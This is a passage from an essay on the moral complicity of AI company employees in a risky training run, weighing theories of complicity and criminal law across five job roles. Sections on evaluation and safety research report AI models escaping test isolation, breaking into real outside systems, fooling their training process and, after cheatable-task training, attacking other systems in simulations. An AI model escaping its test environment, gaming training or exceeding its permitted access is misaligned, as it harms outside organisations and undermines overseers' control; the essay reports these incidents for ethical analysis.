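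One nurse said she closed her eyes and treated people. Lepora and Goodin think "connivance" might describe what she did, but not what the aid organisations did, because they could see clearly what they were supplying. So an organisation and the people who work for it can be complicit in the same wrong in different ways.

### Enabling, facilitating and the nine ways

Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016) uses a shorter list: enabling, facilitating and condoning harm. Roughly, someone who gives the robbers the code to the vault enables the robbery, because they need it to get in, while someone who tells them when the bank is quietest facilitates it. If they could easily have bought the code elsewhere, the person who supplied it seems to have facilitated the robbery rather than enabled it. An engineer whom the company could easily replace could similarly say that she only facilitates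 the training run, but facilitating is still a way of being complicit.

Mellema disagrees with Lepora and Goodin about what a charge of complicity means. He thinks the kind of act that makes someone an accomplice is always blameworthy. They allow that the bank manager is complicit yet entirely blameless. On their view, calling an employee complicit means that she has a case to answer, and she may have a good answer. Their usage is more helpful here because it lets us describe what a safety researcher does for her company without already condemning her.

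Mellema also thinks a wrong can taint an accomplice who isn't responsible for its outcome. On this view, Miriam, the researcher whom Kutz holds accountable for the weapons that result from her laboratory's work, might have reason to feel ashamed of the weapons without being accountable for them.

A much older list comes from Thomas Aquinas, who asked who besides the thief must make restitution for a theft. *Legal versus Moral Complicity* (Mellema, 2011) takes from him nine ways of being complicit: command, counsel, consent, flattery, receiving, participating, silence, not preventing and not denouncing. Flattery includes encouragement, and receiving means covering for the wrongdoer afterwards. The last three are omissions, and Aquinas counted a failure to prevent a theft only if the person was able and obliged to prevent it.

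Aquinas sorted people by what they do, so any item on his list can fall into more than one of Lepora and Goodin's groups. Counsel, for example, is a contribution when it persuades someone but not when nobody hears it. The two approaches lead to different conclusions in a New Zealand case that Mellema describes. Larkin overheard two men planning to hold up a liquor store and decided to help by watching for the police. By the time he arrived, the robbery was over and the police were there. The court held that he was complicit, and Mellema agrees, since he thinks it doesn't matter whether help has any effect. But Larkin's help, like that of the engineer whose project the company cancelled, was never available while the wrong was taking place, so it seems more accurate to blame him for trying to help than to call him complicit.

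### Accomplice or co-principal?

Lepora and Goodin think Kutz blurs an important distinction when he bases complicity on participation. They use "participate" for people who are part of a project and "contribute" for people who help it from outside. If you give a Boy Scout money for his troop's project, you contribute to the project without joining the troop. On their view, only co-principals participate in a wrong, so the employees whom Kutz calls complicit may actually be co-principals, which is worse than being complicit.

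Lepora and Goodin's examples support different answers to whether the infrastructure engineer is a co-principal. They imagine one scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb and another who does a technical job on it purely for pay. They call both complicit in the production of weapons of mass destruction, although building a bomb looks very much like part of producing it. But they write that the actions of the pilots at Dresden could together be said to have constituted the firebombing, which would make the pilots co-principals.

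The training run is more like Dresden. The executives' decision puts nobody at risk until someone carries out the training, which is itself the source of the danger. People who knowingly carry out the run therefore take part in imposing the risk, whereas a recruiter or a chip supplier only helps to bring it about. The infrastructure engineer also behaves as Lepora and Goodin expect a co-operator to. She monitors the run and adjusts her work to keep it on course, even though the plan is someone else's.

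Lepora writes that each co-principal bears full responsibility for the outcome, shared with the others. This is hard to believe of an engineer who has no say in whether the run goes ahead. We could avoid this conclusion by placing the wrong entirely in the executives' decision, but then anyone who carried out an atrocity that somebody else had decided on would be a mere accomplice.

How much blame a person deserves doesn't depend only on their kind of involvement. Lepora and Goodin discuss a case in which Jim shoots a woman because Sam has threatened to kill Jim's wife if he doesn't. Jim is the principal and has done something worse than Sam has, but Sam is more to blame because he acted freely and Jim acted under duress. Similarly, an investor who talked reluctant executives into the training run could be more to blame than the engineer who carried it out, although only the engineer is a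 co-principal.

One person can also have different roles in related wrongs. Someone who helps plan a robbery and then backs out is a co-principal in the conspiracy but only a contributor to the robbery. The infrastructure engineer could likewise be a co-principal in the training run and an accomplice in a later decision to release the model.

### How much a contribution counts

Lepora and Goodin call a contribution definitely essential if there is no possible way for the wrong to happen without it. Their example from Rwanda is setting up the camps without separating soldiers from civilians. If the organisers had kept the soldiers out, as international law requires, the army couldn't have used the camps as cover. Food deliveries were at most potentially essential, and only if the army diverted the food for its war aims and, in some possible course of events, needed it to succeed.

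Potentially essential contributions can be more or less central. To measure centrality, Lepora and Goodin take all the ways the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and calculate what proportion of the total depends on the contribution. Suppose the training run has a 90% chance of finishing, made up of a 54% chance that it finishes with automatic repairs alone, a 27% chance that it finishes after a fault any engineer could fix, and a 9% chance that it finishes after a fault only one particular engineer understands. The centrality of that engineer's work is 9 divided by 90, or 0.1.

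The measure gives odd results when several people could each do the job alone. Suppose four marksmen fire at a prisoner, any one bullet would kill him, and each gun has a 1% chance of jamming. One marksman's shot is essential only if the other three guns jam, so its centrality is about one in a million. Lepora and Goodin can reply that his shot is still definitely essential because it is part of the killing. They can't say the same of an accomplice's contribution. If three other recruiters would have hired the same engineers, the centrality of a recruiter's work is close to zero, and she can again argue that someone else would have done it. Lepora and Goodin say that centrality depends on the size of a contribution as well as the probability that it is essential, but they would have to give size a great deal of weight to rule out that defence.

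Proximity, in their sense, depends on how many chance events and further choices lie between a contribution and the wrong. A programmer who writes general software for large computations is less proximate than one who starts the training run, because many people must still decide to use the software. But distance reduces responsibility only because it makes the result less certain. If every later step at the company is routine, having contributed early does little to reduce an employee's responsibility.

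An early act may also have consequences that nobody can undo. In the camps, everyone who entered automatically received refugee status, and nobody could revoke it, so war criminals gained a legal protection they should never have had. Likewise, once an employee publishes a trained model's files online, nobody can recall the copies, whereas a colleague can withdraw a faulty update the next morning. Lepora also mentions how often someone contributes. Keeping the chips running every week for three months is a greater contribution than covering a single shift.

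A person's relation to the plan matters too. Plan-makers help devise it, and plan-takers follow what others devised. Some plan-takers adopt the plan and try to make it work. Others merely accept it and do only what it says, perhaps even when they can see that this will defeat its purpose. For example, an engineer merely accepts a plan if she notices that her instructions will ruin the training run but follows them exactly without telling anyone.

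Finally, people can share the wrongdoer's purpose to different degrees. Their purposes may overlap only partly, or the shared purpose may be weak or have little influence on what they do. An employee might want the model to succeed but also want her salary so much that she would do the same work even if she didn't care about the model. It is then unclear whether the shared purpose is what motivates her.

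Complicity doesn't require a shared purpose. Soyo_Kim (2025), in *Lepora and Goodin (2013). On Complicity and Compromise (5) Responsibility for Complicity*, quotes Lepora and Goodin's case of a wife who drugs her husband so that she can meet her lover. A doctor who knows the plan prescribes the drugs for a huge fee. He would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another, yet he is clearly complicit. Like the doctor, an employee who cares only about her pay doesn't share her company's purpose.

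### Choice and knowledge

For Lepora and Goodin, a person is responsible only if she acts voluntarily, knows she is contributing, and knows that what she is contributing to is wrong. Culpable ignorance, where she could have found something out and ought to have made the effort, counts as knowledge. If any of these conditions fails completely, she isn't responsible and deserves no blame for complicity.

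Most AI employees would find it hard to deny that they act voluntarily. Unlike a manager who opens a vault at gunpoint, a well-paid engineer has a real choice, because she can usually find other work. An engineer who would lose her visa if she resigned has a stronger but still partial excuse.

People can find it hard to tell whether their work contributes to a wrong. Lepora and Goodin discuss a postman in Nazi Germany who delivered death sentences among the ordinary mail and may not have known which letters would get someone killed. An engineer who maintains a large pool of chips may be just as unsure which model the chips are training.

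Secrecy between teams can weaken both kinds of knowledge. Suppose the fictional company showed the 2% estimate only to its executives and evaluators, and didn't tell the infrastructure engineer what the chips were for. She might then know neither that she was helping to train the dangerous model nor that it was dangerous. If she had no way of finding out, Lepora and Goodin would clear her, because they couldn't say she should have known what she couldn't have known. But she might well know that the company hides its safety results from its staff. When a technology's own developers say it could kill everyone, this secrecy is a good reason to ask questions, and to be suspicious if nobody will answer them.

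In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan distinguish the scope of a person's blame, which is what she is to blame for, from its degree, which is how much she is to blame. They argue that common knowledge within a group, shared intentions and members' influence over one another all widen the scope, so that each member becomes to blame for more of what the others contribute. Secrecy would therefore narrow what the engineer is to blame for. It wouldn't necessarily reduce her blame for her own part, since Collins and de Haan think the degree is mostly within a person's control.

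The condition about knowing that the act is wrong is harder to apply. An engineer may have read every safety report and still sincerely believe that the argument about careless rivals justifies the run. If she is mistaken, she doesn't know she is contributing to a wrong, and she is responsible only if she should have known better. Informed people disagree about whether the argument works, so it would be unreasonable to call everyone who is wrong about it culpably ignorant. It seems fairer to look at how she reached her view, for example whether she would have accepted such a convenient argument from a tobacco company.

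### A formula for blame

Lepora and Goodin hold that how blameworthy an act of complicity is depends on four factors: how bad the principal wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for her contribution, how large that contribution is, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They mean pro tanto blameworthiness, which counts against the act as far as it goes but which other considerations may outweigh. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the relation as a formula:

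blameworthiness = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility appears in both terms, so someone with no responsibility scores zero. Badness refers to the wrong itself, not the person who commits it, so Jim's excuse doesn't lower Sam's score. The formula applies only to accomplices, so it doesn't cover co-principals, whose involvement Lepora and Goodin treat as more than complicity, or people whose acts could never have affected the wrong.

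For example, two accomplices at the fictional company might be scored from 0 to 1 on each factor. Both have a responsibility of 0.8, and the badness of the training run is 1. A recruiter thinks the run is a terrible idea but hires most of the engineers it needs. Her contribution is 0.8 and her shared purpose is 0, so her score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.8, or 0.64. An events organiser badly wants the run to succeed but has only booked a meeting room for it. Her contribution is 0.05 and her shared purpose is 1, so she scores 0.04 for contribution and 0.8 for purpose, or 0.84 in total.

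The organiser surprisingly gets the worse score because the purpose term doesn't depend on how bad the wrong is. Suppose the wrong were only a tenth as bad, say a misleading advertisement. The recruiter's score would fall to 0.064, but the organiser's would fall only from 0.84 to 0.804. Wanting a misleading advertisement to succeed is surely much less bad than wanting a wrong ten times worse to succeed.

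Multiplying shared purpose by badness as well would fix this, since the organiser would then score 0.084 for the advertisement. But she would still score 0.84 for the training run, nearly all of it for her attitude. If she had never booked the room, she wouldn't be complicit at all. Booking a room hardly seems enough to take someone from no blame for complicity to more blame than the recruiter deserves.

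We could instead let shared purpose increase the blame for whatever a person contributes. We would multiply responsibility, badness and contribution together, then multiply the result by one plus shared purpose. The recruiter would still score 0.64, but the organiser would score only 0.08, so the ranking reverses even though blame depends on the same four factors. This version seems closer to the truth, because someone who contributes very little to a wrong but hopes it succeeds is mainly guilty of a bad attitude.

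Another problem with the numbers is that they come from ordinal scales, which give an order but not distances. We can often say that one employee wants the run to succeed more than another does, but not that she wants it twice as much. If only the order matters, we could just as well measure shared purpose from 0 to 0.5. In the original formula, the organiser would then score 0.44 and the recruiter 0.64, so their ranking would change although nothing about the two women had. Lepora and Goodin do offer the formula as a decision heuristic, and the reviewer of their book found the framework "a bit clunky" but thought it would help people think through their situation. The list of factors does seem helpful in that way, but that doesn't justify adding them up.

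Even as a rough aid, the formula works poorly when the wrong is enormous. Suppose badness has no upper limit and helping with one murder has a badness of 1. An accomplice to that murder with full responsibility, contribution and shared purpose scores 2. If we count one unit for each expected death, the training run has a badness of 160 million. A fully responsible employee who contributes a millionth of what it needs scores 160, plus at most 1 for sharing the purpose. So the formula makes her about 80 times as blameworthy as the accomplice, and whether she shares the purpose hardly affects the result. Putting badness back on a scale from 0 to 1, with the training run at 1, doesn't solve the problem, because the murder then has a badness close to zero and nearly all the blame for helping with it comes from sharing the murderer's purpose.

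We can still use the formula to compare colleagues, since the badness of the run is the same for all of them while their responsibility and contribution differ. But we can't use it to compare an AI employee's blame with that of someone who helps with an ordinary crime.

Shared purpose is even harder to apply to an AI company. If the purpose is to endanger people, everyone scores 0, including the chief executive. If it is to build a powerful and useful model, an idealist who hopes to cure diseases scores 1 and a cynic who wants only her salary scores 0. The idealist therefore counts as more complicit under the formula, as under Bazargan-Forward's account.

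People deserve blame for being willing to go ahead despite the danger. In State v. McVay, an American case Mellema describes, a person who knew that a boiler was defective encouraged someone else to fire it up. The boiler exploded and killed a bystander. Nobody wanted the explosion, but the court still found the person who knew about the defect guilty of manslaughter. For AI employees, it would make more sense to consider how readily a person accepts the risk to others instead of shared purpose. The infrastructure engineer, who rarely thinks about the danger, would then be judged more harshly than a colleague who shares all the company's hopes but has argued for delay.

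## Infrastructure, evaluation, product, policy and safety roles compared

Two employees may accept a risk equally readily but do very different things about it, and career advisers already sort the jobs at these companies by type. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people use their careers to do good, published the guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* in 2023 and last revised it substantially in August 2024. The organisation thinks four kinds of work may be worth doing even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall: technical safety research, some governance research and advocacy, designing the company's own safety policies, and information security. It advises people to avoid nearly all other roles, from building more powerful models to marketing and sales, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about them as a force for good.

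This advice implies that the infrastructure engineer and the product engineer should probably look for other jobs, while the evaluator, the policy officer and the safety researcher may have good ones. But 80,000 Hours asks which jobs raise or lower the risk, and someone can lower the risk on balance while still helping with a wrong. To judge complicity, we have to trace each employee's work to the point where it endangers other people.

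### Keeping the chips running

When the infrastructure engineer restarts a failed machine, the training run continues and produces the dangerous model. Her work is already part of the run, so nobody has to decide afterwards to use it. No company can train a frontier model without someone doing this job, but the fictional company has enough engineers to manage without her.

The engineer is much further than the executives from the decision to train the model. She may never have met an executive, and nobody asked her whether the run should go ahead. Having no say makes her less to blame than they are, but it doesn't make her contribution any less direct, just as a train driver who has no say over the timetable is still very close to any accident her train causes.

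80,000 Hours has the impression that scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, does more than any other work to bring society-changing AI closer. If so, an infrastructure engineer who keeps training runs going has a job near the centre of what it tells people to avoid. But her job can also include security work, which 80,000 Hours recommends. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's security drive that spring included setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. An engineer could spend Monday keeping a training run going and Tuesday making it harder for a model to escape. The security work makes the run less dangerous, but she still helped to carry it out.

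For a while, the company can undo what an engineer helps to do. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that it was learning to fool its training process, and went back to an earlier saved version. The engineer can't order this herself, and it won't repair the harm once someone has stolen the model or it has done serious damage.

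She has read the 2% estimate, so she knows the run is dangerous. Her counterparts at real companies may know less than they think. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also reported that, for eleven months, filters meant to stop the models helping with biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats. An engineer there could have known the official rating and reasonably assumed that the filters covered everyone. The engineer would then have known that she was helping to build something dangerous, but been unaware of one particular danger.

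If the fictional company's run is wrong, the infrastructure engineer is a co-principal in that wrong, and her indifference to the danger makes her more blameworthy.

### When a model writes the code

A newer defence for engineers is that the AI wrote the code. Anthropic says this was true of over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that a month earlier the company had put Claude's share of merged code at a "large majority" and said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

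If the figures are right, typing code was probably never most of the job. Suppose it used to take 40% of an engineer's week and now takes no time. She would work about 1.7 times as fast, but she would still have to do the other 60%, which is deciding what to build, checking it and judging whether it is ready.

She now types a far smaller share of the code, but her contribution to the run needn't have shrunk. If she used to write 100 lines a day and now approves 4,500, which is roughly the increase per engineer that Anthropic reports, far more of the system depends on her judgement. An editor who commissions a book and approves every chapter can't disown it on the grounds that she wrote none of the sentences. The engineer can't easily blame the model either. If the model is only a tool, she did the work with it. If it is more like an agent, Blomberg's argument about other people's free choices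 suggests that its part in the work needn't reduce her responsibility.

Nobody can read 4,500 lines a day carefully, so she knows less about each line than she used to. If a hidden flaw in that code disables a safeguard, she may have a decent excuse, as long as she didn't approve the code without looking. But that excuses her only for the flaw, because she still knows the code is for the training run.

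Automation's effect on her replaceability is harder to judge. If three engineers with AI tools now do the work of twelve, the company has less slack and losing one matters more, though it may matter less if the model can also do most of the checking. Her contribution would become small only if the model's changes went into the run regardless of her decision, because her approval would then be a formality.

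### A passed test

Executives use the evaluator's report on the trained model when deciding whether to release it. This gives her a chance to stop a dangerous release, which the infrastructure engineer never gets. But if the company releases only models that pass, every release also depends on her or somebody in her position. A driving examiner similarly enables the people she passes to drive. She isn't to blame for their accidents if she tested them properly, but she may be if she was careless.

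Even proper testing can make things worse if a pass makes the executives careless. Suppose that ten of a company's hundred models would cause a disaster, and that extra precautions at release would prevent half of these disasters. If the company takes the precautions with every model and tests none, five cause a disaster. If it instead tests them all, catches four of the dangerous ones, and releases the other 96 without precautions because they passed, six cause a disaster. If it did both, only three would.

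The evaluator doesn't choose between these policies, but she writes the report the executives rely on. She can state plainly what the tests could have missed, which leaves the executives less excuse for treating a pass as proof of safety. If she finds a problem later, the company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo what the model has already done.

### Tests that endangered outsiders

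In 2026, evaluations themselves put outsiders at risk. To test whether their models could carry out cyberattacks, Anthropic and OpenAI have them break into practice systems. They reduce the usual safeguards for these tests to see everything a model can do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner. In the most serious case, a model obtained login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems.

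According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), during tests in July several of its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

Each of these incidents exposed people outside the company to a risk they hadn't accepted and didn't know about, though none was a catastrophe. If it was wrong to run the tests this way, the evaluators who set them up and ran them were principals rather than accomplices, as were any managers who approved them.

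How much blame they deserve depends on what they could have known. Anthropic reports that neither it nor its partner knew the internet connection was open, but that checking beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives objected that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed for even longer, from January until August.

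In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an AI agent, a model working through a task by itself, take part in unauthorised messaging, and also saw agents using the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't grasp the significance of what the team had seen. Testing resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI commissioned an outside review, but Fortune (2026) reported that it asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out what the team saw in May. Who is to blame depends largely on whether the team warned managers. If it did and they ignored the warning, they deserve most of the blame, and a tester who started a run in July knowing nothing about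 May may deserve none.

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture". Hospitals and airlines review accidents this way for a good reason, because people report mistakes more readily when they don't expect punishment. But such a review leaves open whether anyone was at fault.

Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July it wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. It added that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Even so, since July 2026 no evaluator at these companies can plausibly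 claim not to know that a test might harm outsiders. It would therefore be reckless now to leave a test environment unchecked for leaks, even if the same failure was only careless in January.

### Paying for the next model

The executives spend part of the revenue from the product engineer's coding assistant on the next training run, and she can't take the money back once they have spent it. Her work contributes less directly to the danger than the infrastructure engineer's, because the executives could spend the money on something else. They could also raise some of the money from investors if the assistant failed. 80,000 Hours likewise thinks that building applications does less to speed up AI than scaling does, though good products attract investment that can pay for scaling.

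This makes her look like an accomplice in the training run rather than a co-principal, since she helps to pay for it but carries out no part of it. But some of the danger may come from how people use the model after its release. Her product is how the model reaches them, so she takes part in imposing that danger herself. Suppose that 1.5 percentage points of the 2% risk come from training and testing, and 0.5 from use. She is then a co-principal for the 0.5 and at most an accomplice for the rest, though nobody knows how the risk divides at real companies.

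A company can also move a product engineer to other work. During its security drive in spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for going back. It would be unfair to treat an engineer who spent those months fixing weaknesses as though she had spent them raising revenue.

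The fictional product engineer doubts the 2% estimate, and her work gives her little reason to examine it. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, spent about 22 hours observing people at an unnamed technology organisation, where many data scientists thought that its responsible AI efforts had little to do with their own models. One data scientist skipped the fairness sections of a design template and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. One team completed its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. The study covered one organisation, whose staff were dismissing concerns such as unfairness rather than human extinction, but someone who builds a coding assistant could plausibly think about catastrophic risk in the same way.

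The same researchers found that this inattention can change. They gave 29 practitioners stories about harms AI systems can cause, and those who read concrete and surprising stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones. If a story can make people look for harms, the product engineer could probably have looked sooner. Saying that the danger never seemed to be her responsibility is therefore a weak excuse, especially since she wants to beat the company's rivals and so has a motive not to look.

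### Shaping the rules

The policy officer does not work on the model, and the training run would go ahead even if she resigned and nobody replaced her. Yet she might change the total risk more than employees in any of the other roles, because a law can bind many companies at once. Her effect is remote and very uncertain because it depends on what lawmakers do with her arguments. A legislature can revisit a bill it rejected, but perhaps not before the next model is ready.

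80,000 Hours thinks that governance staff often do useful work but worries about a conflict of interest, since they help companies shape the rules for themselves and their competitors. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company's policy work aims to give policymakers a practical way to manage AI risks across the whole industry. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen expects AI companies to lobby as other technology companies do, to open up markets and avoid real restrictions. To judge a particular policy officer, we have to look at what she asks policymakers for, because neither a mission statement nor a general suspicion of lobbyists reveals much about her.

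In a 2024 letter, Anthropic asked California's legislators to change SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models, so that it would hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes instead of prescribing precautions in advance. The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. After the legislators had made many of its changes, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The original request matters because the wrong at issue is exposing people to a risk. A law that applies only after a catastrophe may deter some recklessness, but it does not penalize a company that takes the risk and happens to cause no catastrophe. A policy officer might have supported the request because she thought rigid rules would backfire, or because she wanted the company to stay free to take the risk. She would be much more to blame in the second case, even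 though the letter would have been the same.

The fictional officer's condition is that regulation mustn't put her company at a disadvantage. Hardly any law binds every competitor in the world, so she could use this condition to oppose almost any law that anyone proposes. If she succeeds, she facilitates the training run by keeping the company free to carry it out.

Her job also gives her unusual duties of honesty. Lawmakers are among the few people who could give the company anything like legitimate permission to impose the risk, and they rely partly on her for information. If she knows about the 2% estimate and tells them that the danger is negligible, she corrupts the process that might have authorised or forbidden the run. If the lie changed no votes, she would still be complicit in the run on Donohue's view, while on a causal view she would be guilty of deceiving the lawmakers but not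 of complicity.

### Safer models that sell better

The safety researcher thinks nobody should be running a 2% risk, but her work may help the company run it, because safer models can also sell better. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers widely regard it as an alignment technique, but it has arguably sped up the whole field by making models more useful.

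An experiment by Anthropic shows how closely safety and usefulness can go together. Claude devised methods for correcting alignment failures, and Anthropic rejected any that degraded abilities it had chosen in advance, however well they corrected the failures.

Ellen adds that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, win over politicians and reassure customers. Research into a model's dangerous abilities can also give colleagues ideas for building new ones. Ellen concludes that technical safety research at these companies does more harm than good. One reader replied that if worried people stayed away, the companies would fill the same posts with people who cared less, and their reputations would still benefit nearly as much. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall, even when it also speeds up AI, though it concedes that people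 disagree strongly about which research does.

Lowering the risk from each model isn't enough by itself to defend the researcher, because her work may also lead the company to train more models. Suppose the company would otherwise train two models with a 2% risk each, for a combined risk of about 4%. She cuts the risk to 1.5% per model, but this makes the models so much more profitable that the company trains three, for a combined risk of about 4.4%. With three models, she would have to bring the risk of each below about 1.34% to make people safer overall.

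Nobody has measured how many extra models safety research leads to, but there is some evidence that it makes each model safer. Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it knew models could cheat on. In simulations, this model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and none of the company's public models given the same tests behaved as badly. So the staff who find and remove such tasks probably reduce the danger, although this evidence comes from the company's own simulations.

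Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in training too long. A reviewer who carelessly dismisses such a warning has contributed to the danger, whatever her job title.

If the company uses the safety researcher's methods in the training run, she knowingly takes part in the run, much as the infrastructure engineer does. She can't withdraw a method once she has published it, but publication may also help rivals make their models safer. Her aim of reducing the risk counts heavily in her favour, but that doesn't settle whether she is justified in taking the job.

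### The five roles side by side

The advice from 80,000 Hours agrees most closely with these judgements about the infrastructure engineer. 80,000 Hours groups product work with infrastructure, although the product engineer is further from the training run. It favours evaluation and safety research, but people in both jobs can take part in imposing a risk, as the evaluators did in 2026. An employee's work matters more than her title, and that work can change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for risk-reducing jobs to try for other roles, and it advises staff to notice when their work drifts.

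The table assumes that the fictional company's training run is wrong.

| Role | Advice from 80,000 Hours | Fairly firm | Depends on disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure engineer | Avoid, unless you trust the company's leaders | Takes part directly in the run, knowing the danger, but has no say in whether it happens | Whether the run would suffer without her, and whether AI-written code makes her easier to replace |
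| Evaluator | May be worth taking | Helps to clear a model for release when she passes it, and is a principal if her own test wrongly endangers outsiders | Whether a bad result would stop a release, and whether a pass makes executives careless |
| Product engineer | Avoid, unless you trust the company's leaders | Helps to pay for later runs, but is further from them than the infrastructure engineer | How much of the danger comes from use after release, and whether investors would replace the lost revenue |
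| Policy officer | Some posts may be worth taking | Isn't needed for the run, but wrongs lawmakers if she misleads them about the risk | Whether her lobbying strengthens or weakens the law, and whether the law would reduce the risk |
| Safety researcher | May be worth taking | Takes part if the run uses her methods, but is much less willing to accept the risk than the infrastructure engineer | Whether her work leads to more models, and whether it lowers the total risk |

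## Complicity before any catastrophe has happened

Nobody has died because of the fictional company's training run, and probably nobody ever will. Philosophers built their theories of complicity on cases of bombing, robbery and murder, in which the victims had already been harmed and the only question was who else was responsible. An AI employee can reasonably ask what she could be complicit in if the catastrophe never happens.

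To test the possible answers, suppose the company has an identical rival. Each company trains a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, without adequate justification, and their employees do the same work for the same reasons. By luck alone, one company's model turns out to be harmless while the other's kills half of humanity.

### A finished wrong or a conditional one

The simplest answer is that the wrong consists in imposing the risk, which both companies have already done. A woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate has wronged her even if the gun doesn't fire. On this risk view, employees who knowingly take part in the two training runs share in the wrong from the moment the risk is imposed, so each of them can already work out whether she is complicit. If the executives had cancelled a run the night before it began, the staff would have helped prepare for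 a wrong that never took place, and so would not have been complicit in one.

But the risk view seems to leave something out. The survivors at the unlucky company would think they had taken part in something much worse than a gamble, and everyone else would agree.

Alternatively, complicity might depend on whether the catastrophe happens, much as someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes nothing unless the friend defaults. The employees at the unlucky company would then be complicit in billions of deaths, while those at the lucky company would be complicit in nothing. An employee could become complicit years later, even while asleep, just as a poisoner becomes a murderer when the victim drinks, so the delay isn't a serious objection. A more serious one is that the lucky company exposed billions of people to a 2% risk without justification, yet on this view none of its staff shares any responsibility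 for doing so.

### How criminal law treats helpers

Criminal law has long dealt with conduct that happens to hurt nobody. Attempted murder is the most familiar example, but reckless endangerment is a better comparison here because an attempted murderer wants someone to die, and nobody at either company wants a catastrophe. Roughly, a person commits reckless endangerment by consciously putting others in danger of death or serious injury without good reason. Someone who fires a gun into an occupied house, for example, commits the crime even if every bullet misses.

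Courts usually require an accomplice to intend to help. When the principal is only reckless, they have had to decide what the accomplice must intend. In *Grissom v. People* (2005), prosecutors had charged a man as an accomplice to an intentional crime, and the Colorado Supreme Court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider reckless manslaughter. The court repeated an earlier test (opinion on FindLaw). It is enough that the accomplice intentionally helps with conduct she knows is grossly careless and poses a substantial, unjustifiable risk of death, even if she doesn't want anyone to die.

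A stricter rule would have odd results. LexPlug's summary of *Riley v. State*, an Alaska case, gives the example of two people who recklessly fire guns together. If one bullet kills somebody and nobody can prove who fired it, both could escape a manslaughter conviction under a rule that an accomplice must intend the death. In Arizona, a defendant whose convictions included three counts of endangerment argued that nobody can be an accomplice to a reckless crime. The court rejected this argument in an opinion available on Justia.

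The infrastructure engineer would seem to meet the Colorado test if the training run were a crime of this kind, because she intends to help with the run and has read the 2% estimate. A chip supplier that doesn't care what its customers do is different, because it is careless about whether it is helping with anything wrong at all. Sanford Kadish, in *Reckless Complicity*, considers three reasons for requiring accomplices to intend their help: culpability, the fear of discouraging lawful business, and the idea that individuals determine their own actions. He concludes that only the last is a real obstacle to punishing careless helpers, and he finds it questionable.

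Some legislatures also punish help with a crime that never takes place. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws (reprinted by Open Casebook), someone who tries to help with a crime can be guilty of an attempt even if the other person never attempts it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal attempt; attempting to aid another* (1972) contains the same rule. It also rules out the defence that the help was impossible, if the help would have been possible had the facts been as the helper believed.

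In his survey *Complicity*, James Stewart (2014) explains that one could treat all complicity as an incomplete crime, comparable to an attempt. A bank clerk who sold a burglar the code to the vault would then be responsible for burglary even if the burglar never used the code. Most legal systems instead tie complicity to the crime the principal commits, though England also has separate offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which apply even if no one commits the crime.

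The comparison with endangerment supports the risk view, since it treats the staff of both companies alike. But it also allows the deaths to count, because after a catastrophe prosecutors could add a charge of manslaughter at the unlucky company, and a helper could be an accomplice to both crimes.

### What links an employee to a risk

Kutz's principle covers risks fairly easily, because it applies to wrongs as well as harms, and a group that imposes an unjustified risk has already done wrong. His later view, that help is enough for complicity if it might have mattered, doesn't require harm to occur either. Bazargan-Forward reports Daniel Yeager's view that people who help with a wrong should be liable for a risk rather than for a harm. Bazargan-Forward himself leaves open whether someone can be liable for an unsuccessful attempt that she made possible.

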